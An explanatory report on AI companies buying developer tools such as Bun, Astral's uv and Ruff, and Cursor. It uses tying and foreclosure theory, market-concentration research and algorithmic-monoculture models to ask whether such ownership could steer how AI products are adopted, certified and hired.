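# Whether AI companies can steer hiring, certification and adoption by owning developer tools

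## What AI companies have bought and built for programmers

Developer tools are programs that people use to write, run, check, store and ship other software. Since 2025, several companies that make leading AI models have bought the makers of such tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, owns Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, owns Astral, whose tools millions of Python programmers use to set up and check their work. SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, owns the code editor Cursor. All three also sell AI systems that write code, and those systems install and run developer tools themselves. Owning a tool might therefore help a company influence which AI products people adopt, how testers certify those products, and who or what employers hire to work with them.

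### One project, from first line to release

Suppose a tennis club wants a web page where members can book courts, and a program that runs each night and predicts which courts will be busy. One programmer builds both, writing the page in JavaScript and the prediction program in Python.

A programmer begins in an editor, which is roughly a word processor for code. Cursor is an editor with AI models built in, and she can pick a model from a menu or keep the default. She may then have a coding agent write most of the code. A coding agent is an AI system that reads the project's files, edits them, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes over many steps. Anthropic's agent is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. If she asks an agent for a booking page without giving further details, the agent also chooses the page's calendar library, database and payment service.

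Both programs need code that other people have written, which a package manager fetches. For Python, Astral's uv installs this code, records the exact versions so that another computer gets the same ones, and keeps projects separate, as Talk Python's *Astral joins OpenAI* (2026), a podcast episode with notes for beginners, explains. The booking page also needs a runtime, the program that executes the code. Node.js is the usual runtime for JavaScript on servers. Bun is a newer alternative that includes a package manager and a test tool.

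Before release, a programmer checks her code. Astral's Ruff flags suspicious lines and tidies the layout. Astral's ty looks for places where the code expects one type of data but gets another, which can cause errors when the program runs (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Unlike these two, a test tool runs the program. For example, a test might try to book the same court twice and pass only if the second booking fails.

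Git, an open-source program, keeps the history of a programmer's changes, and a code host stores that history online where colleagues can review it. Microsoft's GitHub is the best-known host. *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to buy Pierre, a small company that runs a host for code generated by AI agents. An agent that works overnight also needs a computer other than the programmer's laptop. Ona supplies cloud workspaces for this purpose, and The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Ona to run Codex agents inside the customer's own cloud* traces it back to the German company Gitpod.

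A programmer may not want to show a new payment form to every member on release day. A feature flag is a switch in a released program that turns a feature on for some users and off for others. An A/B test uses the same switch to compare two versions. Statsig sells both as a service.

### Open-source licences and forks

Bun, uv and Ruff are open source, so anyone can read their code, and a licence states what else people may do with it. Bun uses the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. On its home page, *High-performance Python tooling*, Astral also describes its tools as permissively licensed.

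Such a licence gives outsiders the right to make a fork, an independent copy that they develop on their own. The possibility of a fork can influence what an owner does even if nobody makes one. Codex is open source and works with models from OpenAI's rivals. *Codex主管Tibo* (2026), Long Yue's (龙玥) Chinese-language account of a podcast interview, reports that Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, explained this by saying that if OpenAI left the rivals out, anyone could fork Codex, add ten lines of code and draw the users away.

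After the Astral sale, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a member of the Astral team who described the worst case for users as "fork and move on". Users can fork the code because released versions keep their licence, even if an owner who holds the copyright puts later versions under stricter terms. But a fork does not include the engineers who know the code, the name that users type from habit, or anything that runs on the owner's servers. Customers cannot fork pyx, for example, a hosted store of Python packages that Astral is winding down after the sale. Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, told Talk Python that the team will release part of the work behind pyx as open source.

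### The purchases

Two of the main deals have a published price. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications*, reported that OpenAI bought Statsig for $1.1 billion, all in stock. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reported that in April SpaceX obtained a choice between buying Cursor for $60 billion later in the year and paying $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. Cursor (2026) announced the completion of the acquisition on 14 August, and Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, confirmed the $60 billion price.

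OpenAI (2026) announced on 19 March that it would acquire Astral, subject to regulatory approval. Marsh said in a Talk Python recording on 2 June that the team had joined about a month earlier, so the sale probably closed around the start of May. Ona's closing date is firm because its co-founder Landgraf added it to the original post, *Ona is joining OpenAI*. Pierre and OpenAI remain separate companies until regulators approve their deal, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026).

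The table's other entries come from the companies' own announcements. Anthropic announced the Bun deal, which Willison (2025) noted on 2 December. OpenAI announced the Statsig deal in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), and also published announcements about Ona and Pierre.

| Announced | Company bought | Buyer | Price | Buyer's stated purpose | Status | Source |
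|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | Statsig | OpenAI | $1.1 billion | Faster experiments across OpenAI's own applications | Part of OpenAI | OpenAI; Crouse |
| 2 December 2025 | Bun | Anthropic | – | A faster, more stable Claude Code | Complete | Anthropic; Willison |
| 19 March 2026 | Astral | OpenAI | – | Letting Codex work directly with Python tools | Complete, about May 2026 | OpenAI; Talk Python |
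| April 2026 | Cursor | SpaceX | $60 billion | Stronger and cheaper coding models, trained on SpaceX's computers | Complete, 14 August 2026 | Cursor; Bloomberg Law |
| 11 June 2026 | Ona | OpenAI | – | Secure cloud workspaces for long-running agents | Complete, 10 August 2026 | Landgraf; OpenAI |
| 4 November 2026 | Pierre | OpenAI | – | Adapting code storage and review to coding agents | Awaiting approval | OpenAI; Newsroom America |

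SpaceX has since renamed Cursor "Grok Build", after xAI's Grok models. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on 30 November, so almost all evidence about the product uses the old name.

Several other deals, smaller or less directly related, follow the same pattern. Cursor bought Graphite, another developer-tool company, in December 2025, and Graphite passed to SpaceX along with Cursor. Also that December, OpenAI (2025) agreed to buy Neptune, whose software lets researchers watch a model change during training. OpenAI has also bought Promptfoo, a testing tool. Nvidia, the chip maker, agreed in August 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models and datasets. In other cases, OpenAI has hired people without acquiring their company or project. It hired the creator of the agent OpenClaw, while the project moved to a foundation. Four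 Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also hired the founders of Git AI, who measure the effects of AI-written code. Such a hire gives the employer the people's knowledge but not, by itself, control of what they built.

In most of these deals, the buyer already depended on the products of the company it bought, which was an ordinary reason to want it. Claude Code had adopted Bun in July 2025, five months before the sale. OpenAI used Statsig to run experiments, relied heavily on Astral's tools and had built the Codex app's file browser and its display of code changes on two of Pierre's libraries. Anthropic's announcement also stated a broader aim, to "make Claude the platform of choice for coders". Any seller of coding software would want that, and the statement doesn't show whether Anthropic would use Bun to achieve it.

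### Claude Code and Codex

The purchases add to two products that the AI companies built themselves, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code began as an internal experiment among Anthropic's engineers and became generally available in May 2025. By November its annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, which Willison explains as the current month's revenue multiplied by 12. OpenAI released the first version of Codex in April 2025. It had more than 2 million weekly users by March 2026 and more than 5 million by June. By then OpenAI was describing it as a tool for research and office work as well as programming.

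Bun had no revenue when Anthropic acquired it. The developer tools bring in little or no revenue compared with the agents that use them, and a buyer that hopes to earn money from a free tool has to do so through something else it sells.

### What the buyers promised

Anthropic made the most specific commitment, saying that Bun would stay open source under the MIT licence and that it would keep investing in Bun for JavaScript developers in general. In a post on Bun's site, its founder, Jarred Sumner, added that the same team would keep working in public and keep Bun compatible with Node.js. Compatibility matters because a project that runs on both can easily switch away from Bun. Sumner argues that developers can trust Anthropic because it depends on Bun itself. It ships Claude Code as a Bun program, so "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." That is a good reason to expect Bun to stay fast and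 reliable, but a weaker reason to expect Anthropic to meet rivals' needs that Claude Code doesn't share. Sumner's post names two other coding agents, FactoryAI and OpenCode, whose makers also build on Bun.

OpenAI made a looser commitment to Astral's open-source tools. It said in its announcement that it "plans to support" them and will explore closer links between them and Codex, but it specified no licence or length of time. In Astral's own post, Marsh promised to keep building in the open. Marsh later told Talk Python that the team might publish more open source inside OpenAI than before, since it no longer has to find something to sell. Willison, who likes and trusts the team, pointed out that OpenAI had little record of looking after open-source projects it had bought. A participant in a thread on the Python community's forum, *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, asked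 whether a whole language should depend on tools from companies "that can just be bought".

OpenAI said that Pierre's open-source libraries will remain open source and that it will contribute to them. Customers of Pierre's paid code host can stay after the acquisition closes, while OpenAI brings the host's features into Codex. OpenAI promised that Statsig, also a paid service, would operate independently and keep serving its customers from its Seattle office, with a "measured approach" to integration. In an undated job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, OpenAI now seeks someone to preserve Statsig's strengths while integrating it "deeply" into OpenAI's product decisions.

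In its announcement, Cursor offered customers better models at lower cost but made no commitment about models from other companies. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the product still offered Anthropic's and Google's models in early December.

The open-source licences are the firmest of these commitments, because the rights they give outsiders remain even if a company changes its mind. The promises about upkeep, independence and continuity are statements of intent, and the announcements set no penalty for breaking them.

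### Adoption, certification and hiring

Adoption means which AI product gets used. A person might pick Claude in an editor's menu, a firm might buy Codex for its staff, or a coding agent might write a call to one company's model into somebody else's program.

Certification can apply to people or to products. A credential is a certificate that a person earns for skill with a product, such as a course certificate in using one company's agent. A product certification is a finding by a tester or auditor that an AI product meets a stated standard. On 13 August 2026, the day before the sale closed, Cursor announced a product certification called AIUC-1, which covers the security and reliability of AI agents.

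Hiring can mean recruiting people who already know a particular product, or using an AI agent to do the work. A tennis club, for example, might advertise for a programmer with Claude Code experience or pay for an agent to maintain its booking page.

### What it takes to show steering

Steering means changing one of these choices from what it would have been if someone else had owned the tool, whether or not the change is harmful. A better product that exists only because of the purchase would count, and so would a menu designed to disadvantage rivals.

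Nobody can observe the same tool under two owners at once, so any evidence of an owner's influence has to come from an approximate comparison. Simply counting users before and after a change of owner is a poor one. If more of Cursor's users turned to Grok after 14 August, for example, the reason might be Grok 4.6, a new model that Cursor and SpaceX had released two days earlier. Programmers might have switched to it even in an editor that SpaceX did not own.

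A better substitute is a similar tool that did not change hands. Say, with invented numbers, that Claude Code's share among programmers who use Bun rose from 20% to 32% in the year after the sale, while its share among those who use Node.js rose from 20% to 29%. The first group gained 12 percentage points and the second gained 9, so at most 3 points are left for ownership to explain:

(32 − 20) − (29 − 20) = 3

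The subtraction works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the sale. Programmers who distrust Anthropic may have left Bun when they heard of the sale, which would raise Claude Code's share among those who stayed even if nobody switched agents. December 2025 is also a doubtful starting point. Sumner wrote that the Bun team had been prioritizing requests from the Claude Code team for several months before the purchase, so some of Anthropic's influence over Bun came from being an important customer. The "before" figure would already include that influence.

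## Economic theory of how a tool's owner can shift other choices

### Four routes from a tool to another product

A company that owns a developer tool can use it to sell an AI model or a coding agent in four main ways: making its own product the default, making the tool worse for rivals, making the tool work better with its own product, or using data from the tool to improve its model. The tools that AI companies have bought differ a good deal in which of these methods they allow.

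A default works when a tool offers a choice and many users never make it. Cursor has a menu of models, so its owner decides which one a new user gets. Bun and Ruff have no such menu, so their owners would need something weaker, such as a starter project with one company's model already set up. The preset model has to be good enough that users don't bother to change it. The user also has to be the person who decides, since a default does little at a firm whose managers have signed a contract with another supplier. Field experiments in other markets have measured how often people stay with a default. If a default causes a rival to lose sales, that can also weaken the rival's product. The *Merger Assessment Guidelines* of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give the example of a phone maker that pre-installs its own social network. Other networks lose users, which makes them less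 worth joining.

Foreclosure means that the owner of an input makes it worse, more expensive or unavailable for rivals. The makers of OpenCode build their coding agent on Bun, so Bun is an input to a rival of Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic could harm OpenCode without cutting it off, and the CMA lists many ways to do this, including slower upgrades, poorer compatibility, closing the interfaces through which other programs connect, and moving research money away from what rivals need. The CMA asks whether the merged company would be able to harm its rivals, whether it would profit by doing so, and whether competition as a whole would suffer. An owner can do this harm only if the input matters to the rival's product and the rival has no good substitute. Anthropic would have little power over OpenCode's makers if they could move to Node.js in a week, but a lot if the move took a year.

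An owner can also improve its own product without hindering rivals. Engineers who work on both Bun and Claude Code can fix a slow start-up in whichever program is easier to change. This wins users for Claude Code if users notice the difference and rivals can't get the same improvement by downloading the next version of Bun. For ownership to matter, it also has to provide something an ordinary customer couldn't get. It isn't obvious that owning Bun does, since Bun's team had already been putting Claude Code's requests first for several months before the sale.

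Usage data can show a model's maker which suggestions programmers accept, which they rewrite and which then fail tests. The maker can use this data to win customers only if the tool collects it, users allow its use in training, and it improves the model in ways that rivals can't achieve with data from their own users. An editor that sends requests through its owner's servers can collect such data during normal use, but a program like Ruff, which runs on the programmer's own computer, doesn't need to send anything back. Anthropic and OpenAI can also learn from their own coding agents, so a tool's data may add little.

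The CMA is separately concerned that a tool's owner could learn rivals' secrets. For example, if a rival tested an unreleased feature with Statsig, OpenAI might learn of it early. An owner that knew a rival's plans could make its own product only slightly better than the rival's, and the rival would have less reason to innovate.

### The single monopoly profit argument

Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another. Economists and lawyers of the Chicago school argued that a monopolist gains nothing by tying, although it seems an obvious way to extend monopoly power. They reasoned that customers care about the total price, so a company that charges more for the second product has to charge less for the first.

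In a 1976 example, the legal scholar Richard Posner showed that a computer's owner can collect its full monopoly profit through the price of the computer, and earns no more by forcing customers to buy its punch cards too. A customer will pay up to $1 for a unit of computing, which takes one second of machine time and ten cards. Competing suppliers sell the cards for 1 cent each, so the owner can charge 90 cents for the machine time. If it instead forces the customer to buy cards from it at 10 cents each, the cards use up the full $1 and the owner has to provide the machine time for nothing. Either way, the owner has 90 cents left after the cost of the cards.

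The same reasoning applies to an editor and the AI models that work with it. If the editor's owner forces customers to use a worse or more expensive model, the editor is worth less to them and the owner has to charge less for it. The owner would earn more by letting them choose the best model and charging more for the editor. On this view, a monopolist that ties two products probably has another motive, such as saving costs or charging heavy users more than light ones.

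However, the Chicago argument requires an owner that can raise the price of the first product. Bun's owner can't raise it much, because the licence lets anyone pass on a copy for free. In *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Nonnegative Price Constraints*, Choi and Jeon (2021) examined a related limit, that a company often can't set a price below zero. A company that would pay people to use its second product can't do so directly, but it can offer them a cheap bundle. Choi and Jeon found that the Chicago argument fails under this limit.

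### Replies to the argument

*Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston 1989, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990) is the best-known reply. The Chicago writers had assumed that many firms supply the second product at the same constant cost, so the monopolist cannot change who competes there. Whinston instead assumed few suppliers, each with fixed costs to cover. A monopolist might then take enough sales from a rival to make it close.

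In an example with invented numbers, only one company sells an editor. Each customer values it at $100 a year, and it costs $20 to supply. The company also sells an AI assistant that customers value at $40 and that costs the company $30 to supply. A rival supplies an equally good assistant for $20 and has fixed costs of $6 per customer. If the company sells its two products separately, the rival charges just under $30 and wins every assistant customer, while the company earns $80 per customer from its editor.

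Now the company sells the two products only as a bundle. It can't earn anything on the editor unless the customer takes the assistant too, so it is willing to cut the bundle's price sharply. The rival can't charge less than $20, and at that price a customer comes out $20 ahead. The company can beat that offer by pricing the bundle, which is worth $140 to the customer, at just under $120. The rival then sells nothing and can't cover its fixed costs. While the rival stays in the market, the bundle earns the company only about $70, less than the $80 from separate sales. Once the rival leaves, the company can charge $140 and earn $90.

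In this version, tying is profitable only if the rival leaves the market. The company has to commit to the bundle in advance, because otherwise it would do best to go back to separate prices. One way to commit is through product design. Whinston mentions the accusation that IBM built extra storage into its computers' processors so that other makers couldn't sell their own storage.

The Chicago argument partly holds for products that people use together. Whinston found that if every use of the second product requires the monopoly product, the monopolist never gains by driving out rivals in the second market, because their products raise demand for its own. The monopolist can gain if customers have a worse substitute for the monopoly product, or if the second product has uses that don't require it. Both exceptions apply to developer tools and AI models, because programmers who prefer Bun can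 use Node.js instead, and people use Claude and ChatGPT for much besides programming.

The rest of Whinston's set-up fits the recent purchases less well. None of the buyers has a monopoly like the one in the example, and Google would not stop making models because it lost some users of one editor. A small company that sells only a coding agent is more likely to be driven out of the market. It is also hard for an owner to commit to tying through an open-source tool, since outsiders can remove whatever ties the tool to the owner's product.

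Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, argued that a monopolist may also tie products to protect the market it already has. In their model, a rival has a better version of the companion product and might later enter the monopolist's main market. The rival also faces either entry costs or network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. If the monopolist ties the two products now, the rival can't sell enough of its companion product to make that market worth entering, so it has less reason to enter the main market later. The tie may lose money at first but be profitable in the long run. Waldman's slides for a US Justice Department event relate this model to the government's case over Microsoft's browser.

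For an AI company, the main market is AI models and the companion product is the developer tool. A toolmaker with many users might later train its own model, and an AI company could prevent this by buying the toolmaker. But the theory requires a monopoly worth protecting, and several companies compete to sell AI models to programmers. A company that already has strong rivals gains less from preventing one toolmaker from becoming another.

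A newer reply, *Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2025), drops some of these conditions. It shows that tying can be profitable without advance commitment and even if the rival stays in the market. Some customers value the monopoly product at much more than its price, so they will take a bundle whatever everyone else does. They give the company's second product a guaranteed group of users, and network effects then attract the rest. Users of a free tool get all of its value without paying, which would give them a strong reason to accept a bundle. But the owner would have to stop people from getting the tool separately, which an open-source licence makes very difficult. AI models also lack obvious network effects, unless data from more users makes a model noticeably better.

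Economists and lawyers still disagree about how much of the Chicago argument holds. In *Tying, Bundled Discounts, and the Death of the Single Monopoly Profit Theory*, Elhauge (2009) argued that tying by a firm with market power generally raises its profits and harms consumers, even when rivals lose few sales, unless the tie also brings efficiencies. One of Elhauge's reasons is that a tie lets a company charge more to people who use the second product heavily. An AI company could do something similar by giving away a tool and charging for its model by use. Seabright (2009) replied that the single monopoly profit theory was more resilient than Elhauge thought, and warned against setting enforcement priorities as if it were dead. Whinston found that exclusion usually hurts consumers but that its effect on total welfare is uncertain.

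### Adding up the gains and losses

Foreclosure has costs, so an owner that is able to do it may still have no reason to. For a tool whose users can choose among several AI models, the yearly sum is roughly:

net gain = (rival-model users × share who switch × model margin) − (users who quit the tool × tool margin) − (own model customers who leave × model margin)

A margin here is the company's yearly revenue from one customer minus the cost of serving that customer. The last term covers people who already pay for the owner's model and leave in protest.

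In an example with invented numbers, a company owns a free tool with 100,000 users who rely on rival models. It makes those models work badly in the tool, and 3% of these users switch to its own model, at a margin of $300 a year each. The company gains 3,000 customers and $900,000 a year. But 10% of its 50,000 existing model customers leave when they hear what it has done, so it loses 5,000 customers and $1.5 million a year. Overall, it is $600,000 a year worse off. If the same number of customers left, the company would break even if 5% of the rival-model users switched.

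The answer changes easily with the assumptions:

| Invented case | Rival-model users who switch | Own customers who leave | Gain | Loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3% | 10% | $900,000 | $1,500,000 | −$600,000 |
| Tool is harder to leave | 6% | 10% | $1,800,000 | $1,500,000 | $300,000 |
| Few people notice the change | 3% | 2% | $900,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Few notice, but the tool is easy to leave | 0.5% | 2% | $150,000 | $300,000 | −$150,000 |

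Small, quiet changes are therefore the more plausible danger. An owner would face the most protest if it cut off a popular model overnight, but might face almost none if it took an extra month to address a rival's bug reports. The CMA also points out that foreclosure costs less when the owner can target particular rivals and treat everyone else as before.

A one-year calculation omits later gains and losses. A company might accept the $600,000 loss if it expected to stop a rival from growing, as in Carlton and Waldman's model, but damage to its reputation can also last for years. The CMA gives little weight even to contracts that promise continued supply, since they may not cover every rival or every kind of harm, and the parties can renegotiate them. But it does consider the financial losses and reputational damage that would follow from ending such a contract. The buyers' public promises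 about Bun and Astral's tools may similarly deter the buyers from harming rivals, because breaking one would give customers a clear reason to leave.

### Free tools and switching costs

The middle term of the sum is zero for a free tool. If 5,000 people quit a tool that earns $100 a year from each, the owner loses $500,000 a year, whereas Anthropic loses no revenue from Bun if they quit Bun. This removes one of the main restraints on foreclosure. The remaining restraint is how easily users can leave or fork the tool. Easy exit also reduces the owner's gain, because the owner can't use the tool to influence the choices of people who have left it.

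A user's decision depends on switching costs, meaning the money, time or risk involved in changing products. Suppose the owner of a tool makes a rival's model run slower in it, which costs a small firm $500 a year in lost time. The firm can put up with the delay, change tools or change models. If a new tool would cost it $300 in staff time and a new model $800, it changes tools and the owner gains nothing. If a new tool would cost $3,000 and a new model $200, it changes models, as the owner hoped.

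An owner trying to foreclose rivals is thus best placed when its tool is hard to leave and its model is easy to adopt. Many coding tools let people change models from a menu, which makes the owner's model easy to adopt and just as easy to drop. The difficulty of changing tools varies more. A programmer can stop using a code formatter in an afternoon, but a firm that keeps years of code and reviews on one host has much more to move.

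A fork makes it easier to switch away from a tool, because users can move to it with few changes to their own projects. But somebody has to be willing to maintain the fork, as past cases of company control over programming tools illustrate. The threat of a fork is strongest when a tool has large business users who can pay for maintenance.

*Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets* (Carlton and Waldman, 2005) examines how switching costs affect a monopolist's reasons to tie. Its products last for two periods, and the companion product can be upgraded in the second. A company that sells the first version can more easily sell the upgrade, so a monopolist may tie early to keep that later profit. If it rents its products instead, it can collect the profit through second-period prices and has no need to tie. Switching costs give it a reason to tie even when it rents, because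 customers get extra value from staying with the brand they used first. AI companies mostly rent out their models, through subscriptions or usage charges, so under this theory their reason to tie would depend on switching costs.

Carlton and Waldman also found that a tie brings no extra return if users can undo it. Its effect is then the same as giving the second product away. This suggests that an owner gains little from presetting an AI model that users can easily replace. However, the customers in their economic model compare every option, while real users often keep a default out of habit or because they never notice it. A default can therefore be worth more to its owner than the economic model implies.

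### Efficiency as the other explanation

The same purchases may simply make products better or cheaper. An owner that earns money from a coding agent has a reason to pay for work on the free tools the agent uses. Bun could not have funded that work from its own revenue. Users of rival agents also get much of the benefit, as long as the improvements stay in the open-source version.

Economists also expect lower prices when a company buys a supplier that was charging a mark-up. Two separate companies each add a margin, which pushes the price above the level that would maximize their combined profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $20 a month per customer to run and that an editor has no other costs. The number of customers, in thousands, is 100 minus the monthly price in dollars. If separate companies own the model and the editor, the model's maker earns the most by charging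 the editor company $60 per customer, and the editor company then earns the most by charging customers $80. They have 20,000 customers and a combined profit of $1.2 million a month. A single owner would charge customers $60, have 40,000 of them and make a profit of $1.6 million a month.

This saving could apply to Cursor, which sells access to AI models, but not to Bun or uv, which are free and so have no mark-up to remove. Any efficiency from those deals has to come from better software or lower engineering costs. Even a real saving at Cursor would steer users toward Grok, because SpaceX could lower Grok's price while Claude's still included Anthropic's margin. Some people would switch models even though nobody had made Claude worse.

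The CMA accepts that mergers can bring such gains, but it rarely clears a harmful merger solely because of them or other offsetting factors. It gives more weight to documents companies wrote in the ordinary course of business, such as board papers and investment plans, than to arguments they prepared for the regulator.

Efficiency and foreclosure can both raise the share of a tool's users who choose the owner's model, so a higher share alone can't distinguish them. The effect on rivals' products is more informative. If Claude Code gets faster on Bun and OpenCode runs as well as before, efficiency is enough to explain why people switch. If OpenCode gets slower or its developers wait longer for repairs, foreclosure becomes more plausible. But a small team that fixes its owner's problems first would also keep rivals waiting, even if nobody meant to harm them.

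## Arguments about concentrated power, and the replies to them

A company that steers programmers toward its own AI model earns more money, but some researchers worry that a few AI companies could also gain power over other businesses, governments or society as a whole. Most of these researchers write about AI models and the computers that run them rather than about developer tools, so their arguments can be sound even if owning a tool has little to do with them.

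### Dependence on a few suppliers

The simplest of these arguments concerns bargaining power:

1. Companies and governments can't work without software.
2. A few firms' AI systems will write most of that software, and the same firms' tools will run it.
3. A customer that can't leave its supplier has to accept the supplier's terms.
4. Those few firms will therefore be able to dictate terms to companies and governments.

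Dependence on AI already extends well beyond programmers. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than safeguards can keep up.

It is uncertain whether only a few firms will supply foundation models, the large AI models that companies can adapt to many uses. Training one costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little, which favours large suppliers. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek (2023) described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead, and saw a tendency toward natural monopoly, where one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several. Little more than a year later, in a revised version titled *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4.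 OpenAI had meanwhile cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92%.

Developers of language models have continued to compete. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) also reports that the number of developers offering the best quality at some price level rose from two to eight in three years, and that a developer usually held that lead for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

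Korinek and Vipra describe two main ways a few companies could still come to dominate. First, through vertical integration, a large technology company that already has market power could combine with a model maker, then cut rivals off from computing capacity, data or customers. Second, the market could tip toward one or a few suppliers, as markets for digital platforms did after years of fierce competition and heavy losses. The comparison is imperfect, because network effects are much weaker for AI models, and they don't know whether training costs or the market will grow faster. But an "intelligence feedback loop" also pushes the AI market toward tipping. A lab with the best model can use it to program the next one, and may pull further ahead each time.

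Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the possibility of such a loop seriously but think AI can't yet do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. A smaller loop is still possible, since a lab could gain a lead from agents that write its code well, even if they can't write a good paper.

Suppliers do not necessarily have much power just because there are few of them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a firm may have a large market share because it is more efficient, not because competition is weak. The argument depends on step 3, whether customers can leave.

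Suppose a government agency could buy an equally good coding agent from a rival, but switching would cost $4 million (an invented figure). Its current supplier could charge up to $4 million more in total than the rival before the agency would save money by switching. This limit holds however essential the software is. It disappears if no rival has an equally good product, or if all the rivals raise their prices together.

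Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers another way to avoid depending on a model maker. A company that runs one on its own machines doesn't need the maker's permission to keep using it. But it does need computing power, and the OECD reports that in 2023 three companies had 74% of the global cloud market and Nvidia had 90% of the market for specialised AI chips. A customer that switches to an open model can therefore end up depending on a chip maker or a cloud company instead. The OECD also warns that open-source products can draw customers into a leading company's wider range of products, although they make it easier for newcomers to enter the market.

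Governments have more options than other customers, because they can change the rules that their suppliers must follow. For example, OpenAI can't complete its purchase of Pierre until regulators approve it. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing from the law on public utilities, which can require a supplier to treat similar customers alike. They also warn that undoing a merger often works badly, because the buyer may already have obtained the other company's secrets.

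Governments may not use these powers in time. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, a newsletter post that draws on a New York Times report, describes governments as mostly debating, drafting and waiting. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. If so, governments would have more time to act before they depended on a supplier. But a supplier would know that an agency that takes years to adopt its coding agent may also take years to replace it.

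The argument applies poorly to open-source developer tools. Anthropic can't demand much from a bank that uses Bun, since the bank can fork the tool or switch to another. A company that hosts the bank's code or runs its agents in the cloud has a stronger position.

### Shared failure

Writers on computer security have long argued that one flaw can harm everyone who runs the same software, just as one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same variety. If many programmers accept one coding agent's suggestions, their programs will share components and sometimes mistakes. A single fault could then affect all of these programs at once, even if each is safer than one a person would have written.

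Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 100 companies has a 1% chance of a serious software failure in a given year. The average is one failure a year, whether or not the failures share a cause. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that ten or more companies fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If all the failures share a single cause, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 companies fail together, and otherwise none do.

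Shared failure is worse than separate failures only if 100 failures at once do more than 100 times the harm of one. That is likely for hospitals, which take each other's patients in an emergency, but unlikely for tennis clubs' booking pages. Shared software also has an advantage over crops, because one repair can fix every copy once somebody has found the fault.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a disaster. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants using either its own human reviewers or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in a random order, and the second chooses from whoever is left.

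The following invented example is simpler than their model but has the same result. There are three applicants, one of them much better than the others. A firm's human reviewers put the best applicant first 60% of the time and last the rest of the time, and the two firms' reviewers make their mistakes independently. The algorithm puts the best applicant first 80% of the time and last otherwise. One firm's chance of hiring the best applicant is then:

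| This firm's method | Rival uses people | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 42% | 36% |
| Algorithm | 56% | 40% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms use it, and each has a 40% chance of hiring the best applicant. Each would have had a 42% chance if both had used people, because the second firm might still notice the best applicant after the first overlooked her. With the algorithm, the second firm sees the same ranking and repeats the mistake.

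Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, an algorithm with this effect exists for any level of human accuracy. The first condition concerns two independent rankings of equal accuracy, π and σ. If π₁ and π₂ are the values of the applicants whom π puts first and second, and σ₁ is the value of σ's first choice, the condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

One condition is that when the two rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its own second choice. A separate ranking is therefore valuable to the firm that hires second. The other condition is that this firm does better when the firm ahead of it ranks applicants less accurately, because better applicants are then left to hire.

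The proof involves finding the accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well using the algorithm or people. In the example this is 75%. If both firms use the algorithm at that accuracy, each has a 37.5% chance of hiring the best applicant, compared with 42% if both use people. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than 75%, both firms would choose it, even though both would do better with people. Above 84%, both do better sharing the algorithm.

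The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one case with three applicants, the total value of the people hired was about 4% lower. In another, with three firms, each firm's result fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. The conditions also fail in some cases, and under one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) examines a related hiring market and sets a limit on how much worse the result can be when everyone follows their own interest. It concludes that monoculture in such markets "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare, but leaves other models for later work.

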